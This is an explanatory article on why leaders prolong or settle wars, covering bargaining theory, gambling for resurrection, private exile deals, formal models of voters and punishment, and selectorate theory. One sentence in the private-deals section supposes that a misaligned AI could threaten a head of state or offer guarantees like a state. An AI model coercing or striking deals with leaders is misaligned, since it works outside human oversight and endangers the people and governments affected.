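# Leaders' personal survival and the ending of wars: gambling for resurrection, private deals and threats from AI

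## Why a leader may want a war to go on when the country would gain by ending it

War termination is the process by which a war ends, either through a settlement or through the military collapse of one side. Scholars have studied it much less than how wars begin. In *How do wars end?*, Strachan (2026) suggests this may be because the process is messy, since wars usually end slowly and sometimes flare up again on the way to peace. Some of the research concerns leaders, who may lose office if they lose a war, and may then be exiled, imprisoned or executed. Leaders who expect this have a private reason to keep fighting after their country would do better to stop, or to trade away some of its interests for a guarantee of their own safety. Researchers disagree about how much of what leaders do in wartime comes from such fears.

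### War as costly bargaining

Many political scientists treat war as a kind of bargaining, in which each side can try to take by force what the other will not concede. The best-known statement of this view is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995). War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, and both governments know this beforehand. They could have agreed at the start to the same division of the prize that the fighting finally produces, and kept what the war destroyed.

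Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory, and call the whole of it 1. If they fight, each wins everything with probability 1/2, and each pays 1/20 for the fighting whether it wins or loses. War is then worth 1/2 − 1/20 = 0.45 to A, and 0.45 to B as well. A prefers any share above 0.45 to war. B prefers peace as long as it keeps more than 0.45 for itself, which means as long as A gets less than 0.55. So any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 beats war for both. This set of settlements is the bargaining range. (In Fearon's own illustration the costs are steeper: two players are dividing $100, and for $20 each they can fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting.)

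More generally, if A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the costs, whatever the value of *p*. Suppose the war goes badly for A and its chance of winning drops from 1/2 to 1/5. The range moves down to between 0.15 and 0.25 but is as wide as before, and A still does better by accepting 0.20 than by fighting on for an expected 0.15. By this arithmetic, a country that is losing should still settle, though on worse terms.

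The arithmetic holds only if the two sides can divide the prize, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other matters, which Fearon thought they usually could. It also requires that neither side has a taste for gambling, so that neither would prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to half of it for certain. This second assumption matters a good deal when a leader's interests differ from the country's.

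### Why a losing side might refuse to settle

The first of three usual answers is private information. Each government knows things about its reserves, its plans and its people's endurance that the enemy does not, so the two can disagree about who is likely to win. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 while B puts A's chance at 0.4. With the same costs as before, A demands at least 0.55 and B offers at most 0.45, so they cannot reach a deal. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side gains by looking stronger than it is, but fighting can. Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, argued that the two sides fight until each has learned enough about the other to agree on the probable outcome. Private information therefore explains the first months of a war better than its fourth year, though a government may still be hiding something late in a war, such as hopes of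 a new ally.

A commitment problem can persist however long the two sides fight. The two governments may agree completely about who is stronger, but one of them cannot credibly promise to honour the settlement later. If B grows more powerful every year, it can promise today to leave A alone, but A knows that B could break the promise in five years and that no higher authority would enforce it. A may then choose to fight while it still has a chance. Fearon traced preventive war to this problem, which is the main rival to any explanation based on leaders' fears. When a government rejects every compromise in a long and ruinous war, its leader may be protecting himself, or the country may have good reason to distrust its enemy.

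Both of these answers treat a country as if it were a single person. Fearon did this deliberately. He wrote in a footnote that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while the population bears its costs, and that he believed such mechanisms were very important in practice but would not explore them. These mechanisms provide the remaining answer, which is a principal-agent problem: the person who decides has different interests from the people who live with the decision. A settlement that gives the country 0.20 may be better for the country than fighting on, but not necessarily for its leader.

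### What the leader stands to lose

*Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) distinguishes three fates for a leader: staying in power, losing power without further punishment, and losing power and then facing exile, imprisonment or death. Winston Churchill lost an election in 1945, after Germany's defeat, and became prime minister again six years later. A leader who can expect similar treatment still has a good deal to protect after losing office, unlike one who expects to be executed.

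What happens to leaders after they lose office depends heavily on how they lose it. In a regular removal, a leader leaves under the country's normal rules, usually through an election. In a forcible removal ("irregular" in many papers), someone uses force or the threat of it, typically in a coup. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) assembled data on how leaders lost office and what happened to them next. About 8% of those who left in a regular manner suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those forced out by rivals or enemies. This is partly because people who have just seized power do not want their predecessor to gather supporters and take it back.

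These rates cover removals of every kind, so they do not give the chance of punishment for a leader who has just lost a war. They do show how much the danger to a leader grows as a coup becomes more likely. At those rates, a leader whose exit has a 5% chance of being forcible has about a 12% chance of being punished on leaving office. If the chance of a forcible exit is 50%, the chance of punishment is 44%. Goemans also gave reasons to expect defeat to make a forcible exit more likely. Officers fear for their careers in the reorganisation that often follows a lost war, and may want to overturn the peace terms. The public has also just seen the leader fail.

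In a moderate defeat, a country loses something limited, perhaps a province or an indemnity. A disastrous defeat leaves the state or its government at the victor's mercy. The difference can be enormous for the population, but it may matter little to a leader who would go to prison even after a moderate defeat. Goemans argued that leaders in mixed regimes, which are neither full democracies nor fully repressive dictatorships, are usually in this position.

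### Gambling for resurrection

Gambling for resurrection means continuing or escalating a failing war because only an unlikely success would save the leader, while further failure would make the leader's position little worse. Country A, in the earlier example, has a one in five chance of winning. Suppose its leader would certainly go to prison after either a settlement giving A 0.20 or an outright defeat. Fighting on leaves the country 0.05 worse off on average, but it gives the leader a 20% chance of staying in office and out of prison. Better terms from B may not change the leader's mind. B will concede at most 0.25, so if the leader needs 0.40 to survive, no settlement is acceptable to both B and A's leader, even though the two countries have a bargaining range.

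The leader in the example fights on because settlement and collapse both lead to prison, not because the punishment is harsh. If a leader who settled could retire in peace and only one whose war effort collapsed went to prison, fighting on would mean a 20% chance of keeping office and an 80% chance of prison, and plenty of leaders would retire instead. A severe punishment that falls only on disastrous losers is therefore a reason to stop early.

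*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) brought the phrase "gambling for resurrection" into the study of war. It analysed foreign intervention as a principal-agent problem in which the head of state knows much more than the voters do. Later writers kept the phrase but changed parts of the model. In *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008), for instance, the leader gambles even though nobody is hiding information.

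Fearon doubted that many leaders had ever been willing to risk their state and regime on repeated gambles, and named Hitler as a possible exception. Goemans and Fey replied that a leader can gamble without liking risk in general. When the war is going well and the leader's position is secure, the leader plays safe, because a further gain would add little and a reverse could be damaging. When the likely outcome means removal, even a cautious leader has reason to prefer a long shot, because a somewhat worse outcome would make little difference and a much better one could keep the leader in office. The taste for risk comes from the leader's political situation, and it can disappear when the situation improves.

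A leader who wants more risk can also create it. Goemans and Fey described two ways to do this in wartime. A commander can strip troops from one part of the front and mass them for a breakthrough elsewhere, which raises the odds of both a great success and a great disaster. Or the leadership can try something new whose effects nobody can foresee. Their main case is Germany's decision in early 1917 to let submarines sink shipping without restriction, which its leaders made knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war.

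In Goemans and Fey's account, supporters cannot credibly promise to spare a leader who makes a sensible peace, because once the war is over they will judge the leader by the result, whatever they said before. This is a commitment problem between the leader and supporters at home, separate from any between the warring countries. The leaders in their model care only about keeping office, so they may gamble on continuing the war even if they expect no punishment beyond losing office. Goemans, writing alone, put more weight on punishment. He argued that the risk of losing office could not by itself explain the length of the First World War, but that the fate leaders expected after losing office could.

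Writers often conflate gambling for resurrection with the related idea of diversionary war, in which a leader in trouble at home starts a conflict abroad to rally support. The reasoning can be almost identical, since a leader who is likely to fall anyway has little to fear from a defeat. But a leader who wants a diversionary war has to find an opponent, while a leader who is losing a war already has one. Some theorists have suggested that foreign governments see the danger of a diversionary war and avoid giving a troubled leader the opening.

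The evidence for diversion is also weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Goemans's review of earlier work included one study that found no significant link between American presidents' popularity and their use of force, and another in which low support for a British prime minister's party did predict more belligerent conduct. He suspected that researchers had grouped leaders who feared an election with leaders who feared a coup. In his own data, international conflict significantly affected the risk of forcible removal but barely affected the risk of regular removal. His example is Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda. In 1978 Amin's army mutinied, the surviving rebels fled into Tanzania, and Amin sent troops after them. Milton Obote, the president before Amin, called the invasion a desperate attempt to escape the results of Amin's plots against his own army. Obote was living in exile in Tanzania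 and was not a neutral witness, but Goemans reports that other contemporaries agreed about the motive. Amin used the war to deal with an armed threat, and rallying the public had little to do with it.

### Private deals

Instead of gambling to change how the war ends, an endangered leader can make a private deal, giving up something that belongs to the country in return for personal safety, money or continued office. Such a deal changes what happens to the leader but leaves the war's outcome the same or makes it worse for the country. The other party may be the enemy, a foreign government offering refuge, or rivals at home who want the leader gone.

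Thucydides describes an early case in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. In 411 BC, when Athens was losing its long war against Sparta, a group of oligarchs called the Four Hundred overthrew the democracy. They told Agis, the Spartan king camped nearby, that they wanted peace and that he would find them more dependable than the fickle populace. Agis did not believe that they controlled the city, so he refused and marched on its walls. As their position grew worse, Thucydides writes, the hard-liners among them were prepared to surrender the city's walls and fleet if Sparta would guarantee their lives. Agis's refusal suggests that such deals are difficult to make because a leader frightened enough to sell the country's interests may no longer have the power to deliver them.

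Some private deals help the country as well as the leader. Exile often serves as what *I'll Be Back?*, a study of deposed rulers living abroad, calls a "golden parachute", a way to coax a violent or unpopular ruler out of power. The country lets a guilty person escape justice but may get an earlier peace, which many of its citizens would think worthwhile, though the same study warns that exiled rulers can stir up trouble at home afterwards. Unlike a gamble for resurrection, which prolongs a war, a private deal can shorten one, on terms that range from good for the country to disastrous for everyone except the leader. A misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could in principle threaten a head of state or offer the same sort of guarantee as a state.

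### The kinds of evidence

Few leaders write down that they are prolonging a war to protect themselves, so researchers have tested the claim in several ways. Records of what happened to leaders can show whether defeat was dangerous, and for which leaders, but leaders did not always feel that danger at the time. Statistical tests compare the length of wars under leaders who had more or less to fear. They cover many wars at once, but endangered leaders tend to govern different sorts of countries and fight different sorts of enemies, so a commitment problem can produce the same pattern. Case histories get closest to the decision itself, through minutes, diaries and letters, although a historian can usually find a case that fits the theory. Experiments can isolate a cause by varying one thing at a time, such as whether an imaginary president wins or loses. However, the subjects are ordinary people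 who do not risk losing power or their lives. Exile offers and threats against rulers come nearest to a direct test, because they change the leader's expected fate during the war. But foreign governments make such offers mostly to rulers who are already in deep trouble, and it is often hard to tell whether a ruler left because of the offer or because the army had stopped obeying.

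## Formal models of a leader who gambles on a losing war

In the earlier example, we assumed that Country A's leader would go to prison after either a settlement or a collapse, and so had reason to gamble. Political scientists have built formal models to work out when a losing leader would fare about as badly in both cases, starting from what voters, supporters and enemies want and know.

### Voters who can judge only by the outcome

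In Downs and Rocke's model, voters know less than the executive, or head of state, about whether a foreign intervention is likely to succeed. They also do not know whether the executive is rash enough to go to war on poor odds or too timid to fight a war worth fighting. When an intervention fails, they cannot tell whether the decision was reckless or sound but unlucky, so they have to judge by the result and remove an executive whose war goes badly.

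This rule has drawbacks even when it works. Voters will sometimes remove a capable executive, even one who made the best possible decision in a difficult case. The rule also distorts decisions once a war is going badly. An executive who ends the war then has failed and will lose office. An executive who continues will probably lose office too, but the war may improve first. The executive therefore has a reason to continue a war that voters would stop if they knew what the executive knows.

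Voters could try to discourage such gambling by being more lenient toward executives who withdraw from a losing war, but an example with invented numbers shows the problem with this remedy. Keeping office is worth 1 and losing it 0, and an executive who stays out of foreign wars is certain to keep office. A rash executive gains an extra 0.3 from intervening, whatever the outcome, perhaps because he enjoys the glory. If an intervention starts badly, fighting on has a one in ten chance of rescuing it.

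Under a strict rule, voters remove any executive whose intervention fails. An executive in trouble will then fight on, because a 10% chance of keeping office is better than none. But the rule does discourage rash wars, since the rash executive intervenes only if the chance of early success is better than two in three. If voters instead forgive half of the executives who withdraw promptly, an executive in trouble will withdraw, because withdrawing gives a 50% chance of keeping office and fighting on gives only 10%. However, an executive whose intervention goes badly is now more likely to keep office, so the rash executive will start more wars, intervening whenever the chance of early success is above 40%.

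A harsher rule would not help either. Removal is the worst penalty voters can impose, so once it is certain, they have no further way to deter an executive from fighting on. A harsher rule also makes timid executives more timid. An executive who gets no pleasure from intervening and can only lose by it will stay out even when success is 95% likely, unless voters also punish inaction. Downs and Rocke analysed strategies against both faults and found that the mechanism needed to deter adventurism also causes gambling for resurrection.

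Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, asked which rule for rewarding and punishing leaders would serve citizens best in a crisis that has not yet become a war. They judged rules by the behaviour they bring about, not by whether leaders deserve the reward or punishment. Under the best rule, citizens always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. Whether they should also punish a leader for settling when he could have gone to war depends on the status quo and on how much harm the war would do. So citizens may do well to punish a retreat even if they are glad of it when it happens. The punishment discourages leaders from starting crises carelessly, but it also gives a leader who has already started one a reason not to retreat.

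### When a moderate defeat is as dangerous as a disastrous one

In the example above, the worst that can happen to the leader is removal from office. Goemans added exile, prison and death. Punishment is called truncated when a moderate defeat already brings the maximum, so a worse defeat does not increase the leader's punishment.

Once both sides broadly agree on who is losing, the losing leader can settle for a moderate defeat or fight on. To keep things simple, suppose that fighting on ends either in a late victory, with probability *q*, or in disaster. Let *M* be what a moderate defeat is worth to the leader and *D* what a disastrous one is worth. If victory keeps the leader in office, and office is worth 1, the leader continues when

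*q* · 1 + (1 − *q*) · *D* > *M*

which is the same as *q* > (*M* − *D*) / (1 − *D*).

In this illustration with invented payoffs, losing office safely is worth 0.4, punishment is worth −1, and the chance of a late victory is 0.15.

| Leader | *M* | *D* | Continues if *q* is above | Decision at *q* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0.4 | −1 | 0.7 | Settles |
| Dictator who survives a moderate defeat | 1 | −1 | 1 (never) | Settles |
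| Leader of a mixed regime | −1 | −1 | 0 | Continues |

After a limited defeat, a democratic leader can expect to lose an election but leave office safely, and a dictator can suppress the discontent. The leader of a mixed regime has too little repressive power to stay in office and no safe way to leave it, so this leader continues a war that the other two would end, given the same odds and the same terms on offer.

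The pattern in the table follows Goemans's argument, except that he thought punishment after a moderate defeat *likely* for leaders of mixed regimes, while the table makes it certain. The result is sensitive to this simplification. If settling gives the mixed-regime leader a one in five chance of a safe retirement, *M* rises to −0.72 and the leader continues only if *q* is above 0.14, so a *q* of 0.15 is barely enough. With the same *q* and a three in ten chance of a safe retirement, the leader settles.

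The democrat's caution also depends on the assumption that somebody can punish a democrat after a disaster. An invading army can do that, but a president who loses to a guerrilla army on the other side of an ocean can expect to retire in peace however badly the war ends. *M* and *D* are then both 0.4, and the democrat continues at any *q* above zero, like the leader of a mixed regime. Voters had the same problem when removal was their only penalty.

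Punishment still matters in such cases because it raises the value of fighting on for a small chance of victory. With *q* at 0.15, fighting on adds 0.30 to the mixed-regime leader's expected payoff, but only 0.09 to that of a democrat who risks nothing worse than retirement. The formula leaves out any concern for the soldiers or the country. A fairly modest concern would make the democrat stop, but it would take a much stronger one to stop the mixed-regime leader. This partly reconciles the view that fear of losing office is enough to cause gambling with Goemans's view that it was not enough in the First World War.

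### How a leader's fears narrow the bargaining range

Goemans's argument concerns one leader's choice between settling and continuing. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, built the leader's fate into the bargaining between two countries. The leader's utility is

*u* = *z* · *v* + *O* + (*I* − *O*) · Pr(stay | *z*, war or peace) − the leader's cost of war

Here *z* is the share of the disputed prize that the leader's country gets, and *v* is the value of the whole prize to the leader. *I* is the value of being in office, and *O* is the value of being out of office, including any punishment. Pr(stay | *z*, war or peace) is the probability that the leader stays in office, given the share and whether the country fought for it. The leader gets *O* either way, plus *I* − *O* if he stays in office. The last term drops out if there is no war.

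A simplified version shows how this affects bargaining. Suppose that each extra unit of the prize raises the leader's chance of staying in office by *s*, in war and in peace alike. A larger share is then valuable to the leader for its own sake, and again because it protects his position. As before, *p* is the chance of winning everything in a war, and *c* is now the leader's own cost of fighting. The smallest share the leader will accept is

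*p* − *c* / (*v* + (*I* − *O*) · *s*)

If a leader's job does not depend on the outcome, *s* is zero, and with *v* equal to 1 the leader would concede as much as *c* to avoid a war. A higher *s* makes the leader concede less, and so does a lower *O*, which widens the gap between being in office and being out. Both changes make territory more valuable to the leader without changing the cost of fighting. Because *s* is multiplied by the gap, harsh punishment has no effect on a leader whose survival does not depend on the outcome.

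With the earlier payoffs and the punishment rates in *Which Way Out?* (8% after a regular removal and 80% after a forcible one), *O* averages about 0.29 for a leader who can only lose office regularly and −0.72 for one who can only lose it by force. Suppose *s* is 0.2 for the first leader and 0.8 for the second, *c* is 0.05 and *v* is 1. The first will concede up to 0.044 to avoid war, and the second only 0.021. The bargaining range is therefore 0.088 wide between two leaders of the first kind and 0.042 between two of the second.

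Even the narrower range contains settlements that both leaders prefer to war, but a smaller disagreement about the chance of winning can rule them out. Suppose country A puts its chance of winning at 0.525 and country B puts A's chance at 0.475. Leaders who expect a regular removal can still find a settlement, but those who expect a forcible one cannot. Fighting may also protect a leader whatever the result, for instance by keeping restless officers at the front. A leader who gains enough safety this way will turn down a settlement that gives the country as much as it could expect to win by fighting.

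These results seem to conflict with the table, in which the prospect of severe punishment after a disaster makes the democrat settle, because *O* applies to every loss of office, including one that follows a small concession, while the table treats the two defeats separately. Lowering *D* alone makes a leader more willing to settle, but lowering *M*, or both together, makes him less willing. So a foreign power or a court that wants to end a war by threatening its leader has to make sure that the threat doesn't apply to a leader who settles.

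Debs and Goemans used their model to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. They argued that democratic leaders' hold on office depends relatively little on the outcome of a war and that these leaders fare relatively well after losing office, so concessions are less risky for them. Many other scholars argue nearly the opposite, that democracies are cautious because voters hold leaders to account for failure more strictly than the supporters of other leaders do. Selectorate theory, for instance, predicts that democratic leaders will try harder to win because they are more likely to lose their jobs if they fail.

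### Why supporters do not simply replace the leader

If ministers and generals can see that a leader is prolonging a lost war for his own sake, they could promise him a quiet retirement or replace him with someone who would make peace. The promise is subject to the commitment problem that Goemans and Fey identified. Voters in their model can't make such a promise binding, even though they would be better off if they could.

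Replacing the leader works only if the successor has less to fear from a peace without gains. According to Goemans and Fey, the army, the bureaucracy and the conservative parties in Germany in 1916 all believed that such a peace would bring revolution, so another member of the same elite would have needed much the same terms. In other countries, the leader's colleagues may depend on him for their positions and cannot be sure that a successor would keep them on.

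People with the best access to a leader may also share the blame for the war. *Who Punishes the Leader*, a study of coups during civil wars, distinguishes coup attempts led by members of the ruling coalition from those led by outsiders. Leaders responsible for starting the war were more likely to face coup attempts from outside the coalition. One possible reason is that insiders who helped to start the war expected to fall with the leader. Losing a war against another state, rather than a civil war, may divide a government differently.

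The objection still has some force. In the illustration, a successor who had no part in starting the war might keep office after a moderate defeat. That would put *M* at 1, and such a leader would settle. Models with a single leader leave out this possibility, so they probably overstate how long a country will keep gambling when a politician who opposed the war from the start is available to take over.

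### Why the enemy does not offer terms that save the leader

The winning side has its own reason to help the losing leader, since the leader's gamble might succeed. The winner could end the war by offering slightly better terms, enough to keep the leader in office. Goemans and Fey call this extra concession a bargaining premium, and their model gives conditions under which the winner will refuse to offer it.

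Each leader in the model needs the support of at least half of a group of supporters. Each supporter is more likely to back the leader if the country gets a larger share of the prize. If there are 200 supporters and each backs the leader with a probability of 45%, the leader has less than a 10% chance of surviving. If the probability is 55%, the leader's chance of surviving is more than 90%. A small improvement in support therefore matters a great deal near 50% and very little elsewhere. Suppose the losing leader can swap a certain 45% for an even chance of 35% or 55%. Average support is the same, but the chance of survival rises from under 10% to more than 45%.

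The winning leader must also satisfy his supporters. Suppose he needs half of the prize to survive. If the losing leader needs 40%, they can divide it so that both keep their jobs. If the losing leader needs two thirds, their needs add up to more than the whole prize, so any settlement that saves one will bring down the other. The winning leader then does better to let his opponent gamble, since the gamble will probably fail. Goemans and Fey proved that, with enough supporters on each side, the losing leader gambles if the outcome matters more to his supporters than to the winner's, and the two sides settle if it matters less.

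They thought this described Britain's position in December 1916. The British government knew that Germany might soon order its submarines to attack all shipping. Even so, David Lloyd George, the new prime minister, publicly demanded complete restitution and full reparation, terms that British leaders knew Germany would reject. Those leaders were confident of eventual victory and preferred to risk the submarine attacks.

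The model leaves out the casualties and expense of fighting. Goemans and Fey argued that including them would not change the basic result, because a leader who strictly prefers to gamble would accept some of both for the chance to do so. That is reasonable for the losing leader, but a winner who expects another year of heavy casualties has more reason than the model allows to offer the better terms that would persuade him to settle. The greater the expected losses, the less well their explanation accounts for a winner's refusal to offer those terms. The winner could also protect the leader while conceding less, by offering him refuge abroad instead of better terms for his country.

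### Elections that lead to losing wars

Voters in Downs and Rocke's model prolong wars by giving a failing executive a reason to gamble. Arena (2015) argued in *Crisis bargaining, domestic opposition, and tragic wars* that party competition can produce a long losing war even when every politician involved knows how it will end. Arena was trying to explain why the United States differed from other democracies. Since 1945, the median interstate war involving a democracy other than the United States had lasted about a month and a half, and most such wars had ended in clear victory. The United States had fought five interstate wars in that period, and only one produced a quick victory.

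Arena's model has a government, an opposition party and a foreign adversary. The opposition wants to win office but also cares about the country. It first calls for peace or war. The adversary then proposes terms, and war begins if the government rejects them. During the war, the opposition may change its position before the government decides whether to quit or continue. Voters pay more attention when the government goes against the opposition's advice, so the government gets more credit for a good result and more blame for a bad one.

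Suppose everyone knows that the war would go badly. If the opposition calls for peace, the government will hardly dare to fight, because it alone would take the blame for the defeat. The adversary knows this and demands very harsh terms. An opposition that cares about the country may therefore call for war, to strengthen the government's hand. The government would then take the blame for accepting a poor settlement, so the adversary must offer better terms to avoid war. If the losses from fighting are small enough, the adversary may prefer war. Once the war starts, the opposition turns against it, as it had planned.

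At this point the government may quit, since that only follows the opposition's new advice, or it may keep fighting. In one of Arena's numerical examples, outcomes run from −1 to 1, with the status quo at 0. A short war ends at −0.9 and a long one at −0.2, and the government feels a loss twice as heavily when it has defied the opposition. Quitting after a short war gives it −0.95, which is −0.9 less 0.05 for the cost of fighting. Continuing gives it −0.4, which is twice −0.2, less the cost of the long war, so it does better to continue as long as that cost is below 0.55.

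Arena pointed out that the government here is fighting to lose less badly rather than gambling for resurrection, because it knows the result in advance. The public is not necessarily worse off than under the only peace on offer, which would have been extremely unfavourable. Arena called these wars tragic because more people die in them than had to. They require a country that can fight with little harm to itself in a place where it is unlikely to win, and few democracies besides the United States have had both the means and the occasion.

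The main illustration is Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson told his wife in 1965 that he had to choose between crashing the plane and jumping out without a parachute. In a recorded conversation with the newspaper publisher John Knight, he agreed that the long-range odds were against the United States, but worried about what Republicans would say if he withdrew. Arena did not offer this as a full explanation of the war. Johnson also feared that other countries would fall to communism after South Vietnam, and some historians think he was protecting his domestic programme.

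Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, likewise found that Democratic presidents sometimes have an incentive to fight wars they will not win. Trager argues that because voters respond to party labels, members of Congress gain by acting as their party's reputation suggests, while presidents gain by doing the opposite. Republicans faced political pressure too, and in 1971 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, advised Richard Nixon to delay ending the Vietnam War so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 election.

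Arena's results depend on voters responding to what politicians say and then judging the government by what happens, without asking whether it had a better choice. If voters ignored the opposition's advice, the government would behave much like a single person bargaining for the country. Arena cited several studies suggesting that voters are this uncritical, including Healy and Malhotra (2009), which found that voters reward governments for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Arena also held that the Korean War ended Harry Truman's presidency and that Vietnam ended Johnson's. These cases fit poorly with Debs and Goemans's claim that a democrat's career depends less on the outcome of a war than a dictator's does. But the claim is only comparative, and both presidents retired safely.

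## Selectorate theory: whose support a leader needs, and what that implies for war and for deals

In Debs and Goemans's model, how much a leader will concede depends on how strongly the result of a war affects his chance of staying in office. Selectorate theory tries to explain why that link is strong in some countries and weak in others. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed it from the late 1990s and set it out in full in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assumed that all leaders want to stay in office, and classified countries by how many people a leader has to satisfy to do so.

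### Supporters, rewards and loyalty

The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and its size is *S*. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate, but the winning coalition can be much smaller than a majority. In a two-party parliamentary system, a prime minister needs just over half the seats and just over half the votes in each, so about a quarter of the voters is enough. In a one-party state the selectorate may be the party's members, and the winning coalition a small group of officials and generals.

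Leaders reward their supporters with private goods, which only supporters receive, and public goods, which benefit everyone in the country. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of how the number of supporters a leader needs affects the choice between them. A leader has $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to each person. If he needs 10 supporters, he can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. If he needs 100, he can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two are worth the same to each supporter.

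Most policies mix the two kinds of reward. National defence protects everyone, but a leader can steer defence contracts to his friends. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also cited Robert Bates's work on African governments that made farmers sell their crops at low fixed prices and then offered subsidised seed, fertiliser and loans. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, but the government could choose who got the subsidies.

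In the theory, a larger selectorate makes a coalition of the same size more loyal. A challenger has to win over some of the leader's supporters, and can promise them places in the new coalition. But he cannot commit himself to keeping that promise, since once in power he may find people he prefers. The theory gives each supporter a *W*/*S* chance of a place under the new leader. For ten generals, that is 1% in a selectorate of 1,000 officers and 50% in a selectorate of 20. The generals in the larger selectorate have much more to fear from a change of leader, so their leader can give them less and still keep their support. Stalin's subordinates were in a similar position. The tsars had filled senior posts from the aristocracy, but Stalin could promote almost anyone, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family, and his subordinates knew how easily he could replace them.

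### When a supporter stays

Debs and Goemans condensed the theory into a single condition. A member of the winning coalition goes on supporting the leader if

(1 − *g*)*R*/*W* + *μ* + *V*(*z*) ≥ *c* + *R*/*S*

The left side is what the supporter gets from the present leader. *R* is the government's resources and *g* is the share of them that the leader spends on public goods, including the war effort. He divides the rest among his *W* supporters as private goods. *μ* is the leader's competence in other matters, *z* is the result of the war, and *V*(*z*) is its value to the supporter. The right side is what the supporter can expect from a challenger, whose competence is *c*. The last term is the chance of a place in the new coalition, *W*/*S*, times the private goods that come with it, *R*/*W*, which equals *R*/*S*.

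Suppose that *R* is 100 and *S* is 1,000, that the leader and the challenger are equally competent, and that the leader spends everything on private goods. The table compares a coalition of 10 with one of 500.

| | *W* = 10 | *W* = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Private goods each supporter gets from the leader | 10 | 0.2 |
| Private goods each can expect from a challenger | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst war result a supporter will put up with | −9.9 | −0.1 |
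| Total cost of keeping the coalition after a defeat worth −1 to each supporter | 11 | 550 |

A defeat worth −1 leaves the small-coalition leader in office, because his supporters are still far better off with him than with a challenger. He could cut their pay to 1.1 each and still stay in office. The large-coalition leader would also have to pay 1.1 each, but to 500 people, which is more than five times everything his government has, so he can keep his job only by avoiding the defeat.

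Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, give Saddam Hussein as an example of the first kind of leader. He invaded Kuwait in 1990, after more than ten years in power, and a US-led coalition drove his army out. His core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed.

### Choosing wars and fighting them

The theory predicts that large-coalition leaders will be more careful about which wars they enter. Suppose that for each leader in the table, keeping office is worth 1, personally winning a war is worth another 0.2, and fighting subtracts 0.05. Both keep office if they stay at peace. The small-coalition leader also keeps office whether he wins or loses a war, so he gains from any war that he has more than a 25% chance of winning. The large-coalition leader keeps office only if he wins, so he needs a chance of more than 87.5%.

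Once in a war, a large-coalition leader should also try harder to win than a small-coalition leader. In the simplest version of the theory, a leader diverts resources to the war if victory is worth more to each supporter than the *R*/*W* in private goods that the supporter gives up. In the example, victory must be worth more than 10 to each member of the small coalition, but only more than 0.2 to each member of the large one. The small-coalition leader needs to hold back only 11 to survive a defeat, and anything else he puts into the war is money he could have kept.

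The four authors saw the same contrast in two pieces of military advice. Sun Tzu, who wrote for a monarch, held that a skilful commander does not levy troops a second time. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, said in 1984 that the United States should send troops to fight only when its vital interests were at stake, and then with the clear intention of winning.

A leader who moves money from his friends to the army improves the country's prospects on average, and his supporters may well approve. A gamble for resurrection does not improve those prospects on average, but both look like escalation from outside. A finding that democracies put more into wars that have dragged on therefore cannot show whether their leaders are serving the voters or themselves.

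Selectorate theory also allows for an exception. If a small-coalition leader learns during a war that his survival is in much greater danger than he first thought, he too has reason to make a great effort. The theory predicts that this will be fairly rare because, on its account, defeated autocrats lose office less often than defeated democrats. Other researchers dispute that comparison.

The researchers who built selectorate theory already knew that democracies rarely fight each other and usually win their wars, so explaining those facts was a weak test of the theory. In 2004 they published tests of five new predictions, using data on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. They compared how the odds of victory affected each kind of leader's willingness to fight a war, or to take part in a dispute involving threats or limited force short of war.

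Large-coalition leaders were less willing than small-coalition leaders to fight when their odds were not overwhelming. They were also selective about lesser disputes, though less so than about wars, as one would expect if losing a dispute does less political damage. The odds made no such difference to small-coalition leaders. When a war did not end quickly, democracies tried harder than autocracies to win it, and demobilised much more slowly afterwards. The results on selectivity held whether the odds were treated as a continuous scale or split at a threshold, and all the results held in tests that compared each country only with itself over time.

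These results fit the theory well, but they do not show that coalition size is the cause. The original report uses "large coalition" and "democracy" interchangeably. Democracies also have opposition parties and a free press, which might keep a government out of a bad war even if its leader needed no more supporters than an autocrat does.

### Why a leader with few supporters is cheap to buy

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith applied the theory to foreign aid, which they treated as payment to a government for changing a policy in a way that the donor wants and the government's own people dislike. A standard example is Egypt's peace with Israel, which was unpopular in Egypt.

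The $1,000 example shows why a leader's price for a concession depends on the size of his coalition. Suppose the concession costs each of a country's 1,000 residents the equivalent of $2. A leader who needs 10 supporters can compensate them for $20 in total, so he will sell for anything above that. A leader who needs 100 supporters would have to pay them $200 in cash or provide a public good worth $2 to every resident, which costs $100 at the earlier rate. His price is therefore $100, five times as high. The public good also compensates all 1,000 residents, whereas the first leader's payments leave 990 people uncompensated for their $2 loss.

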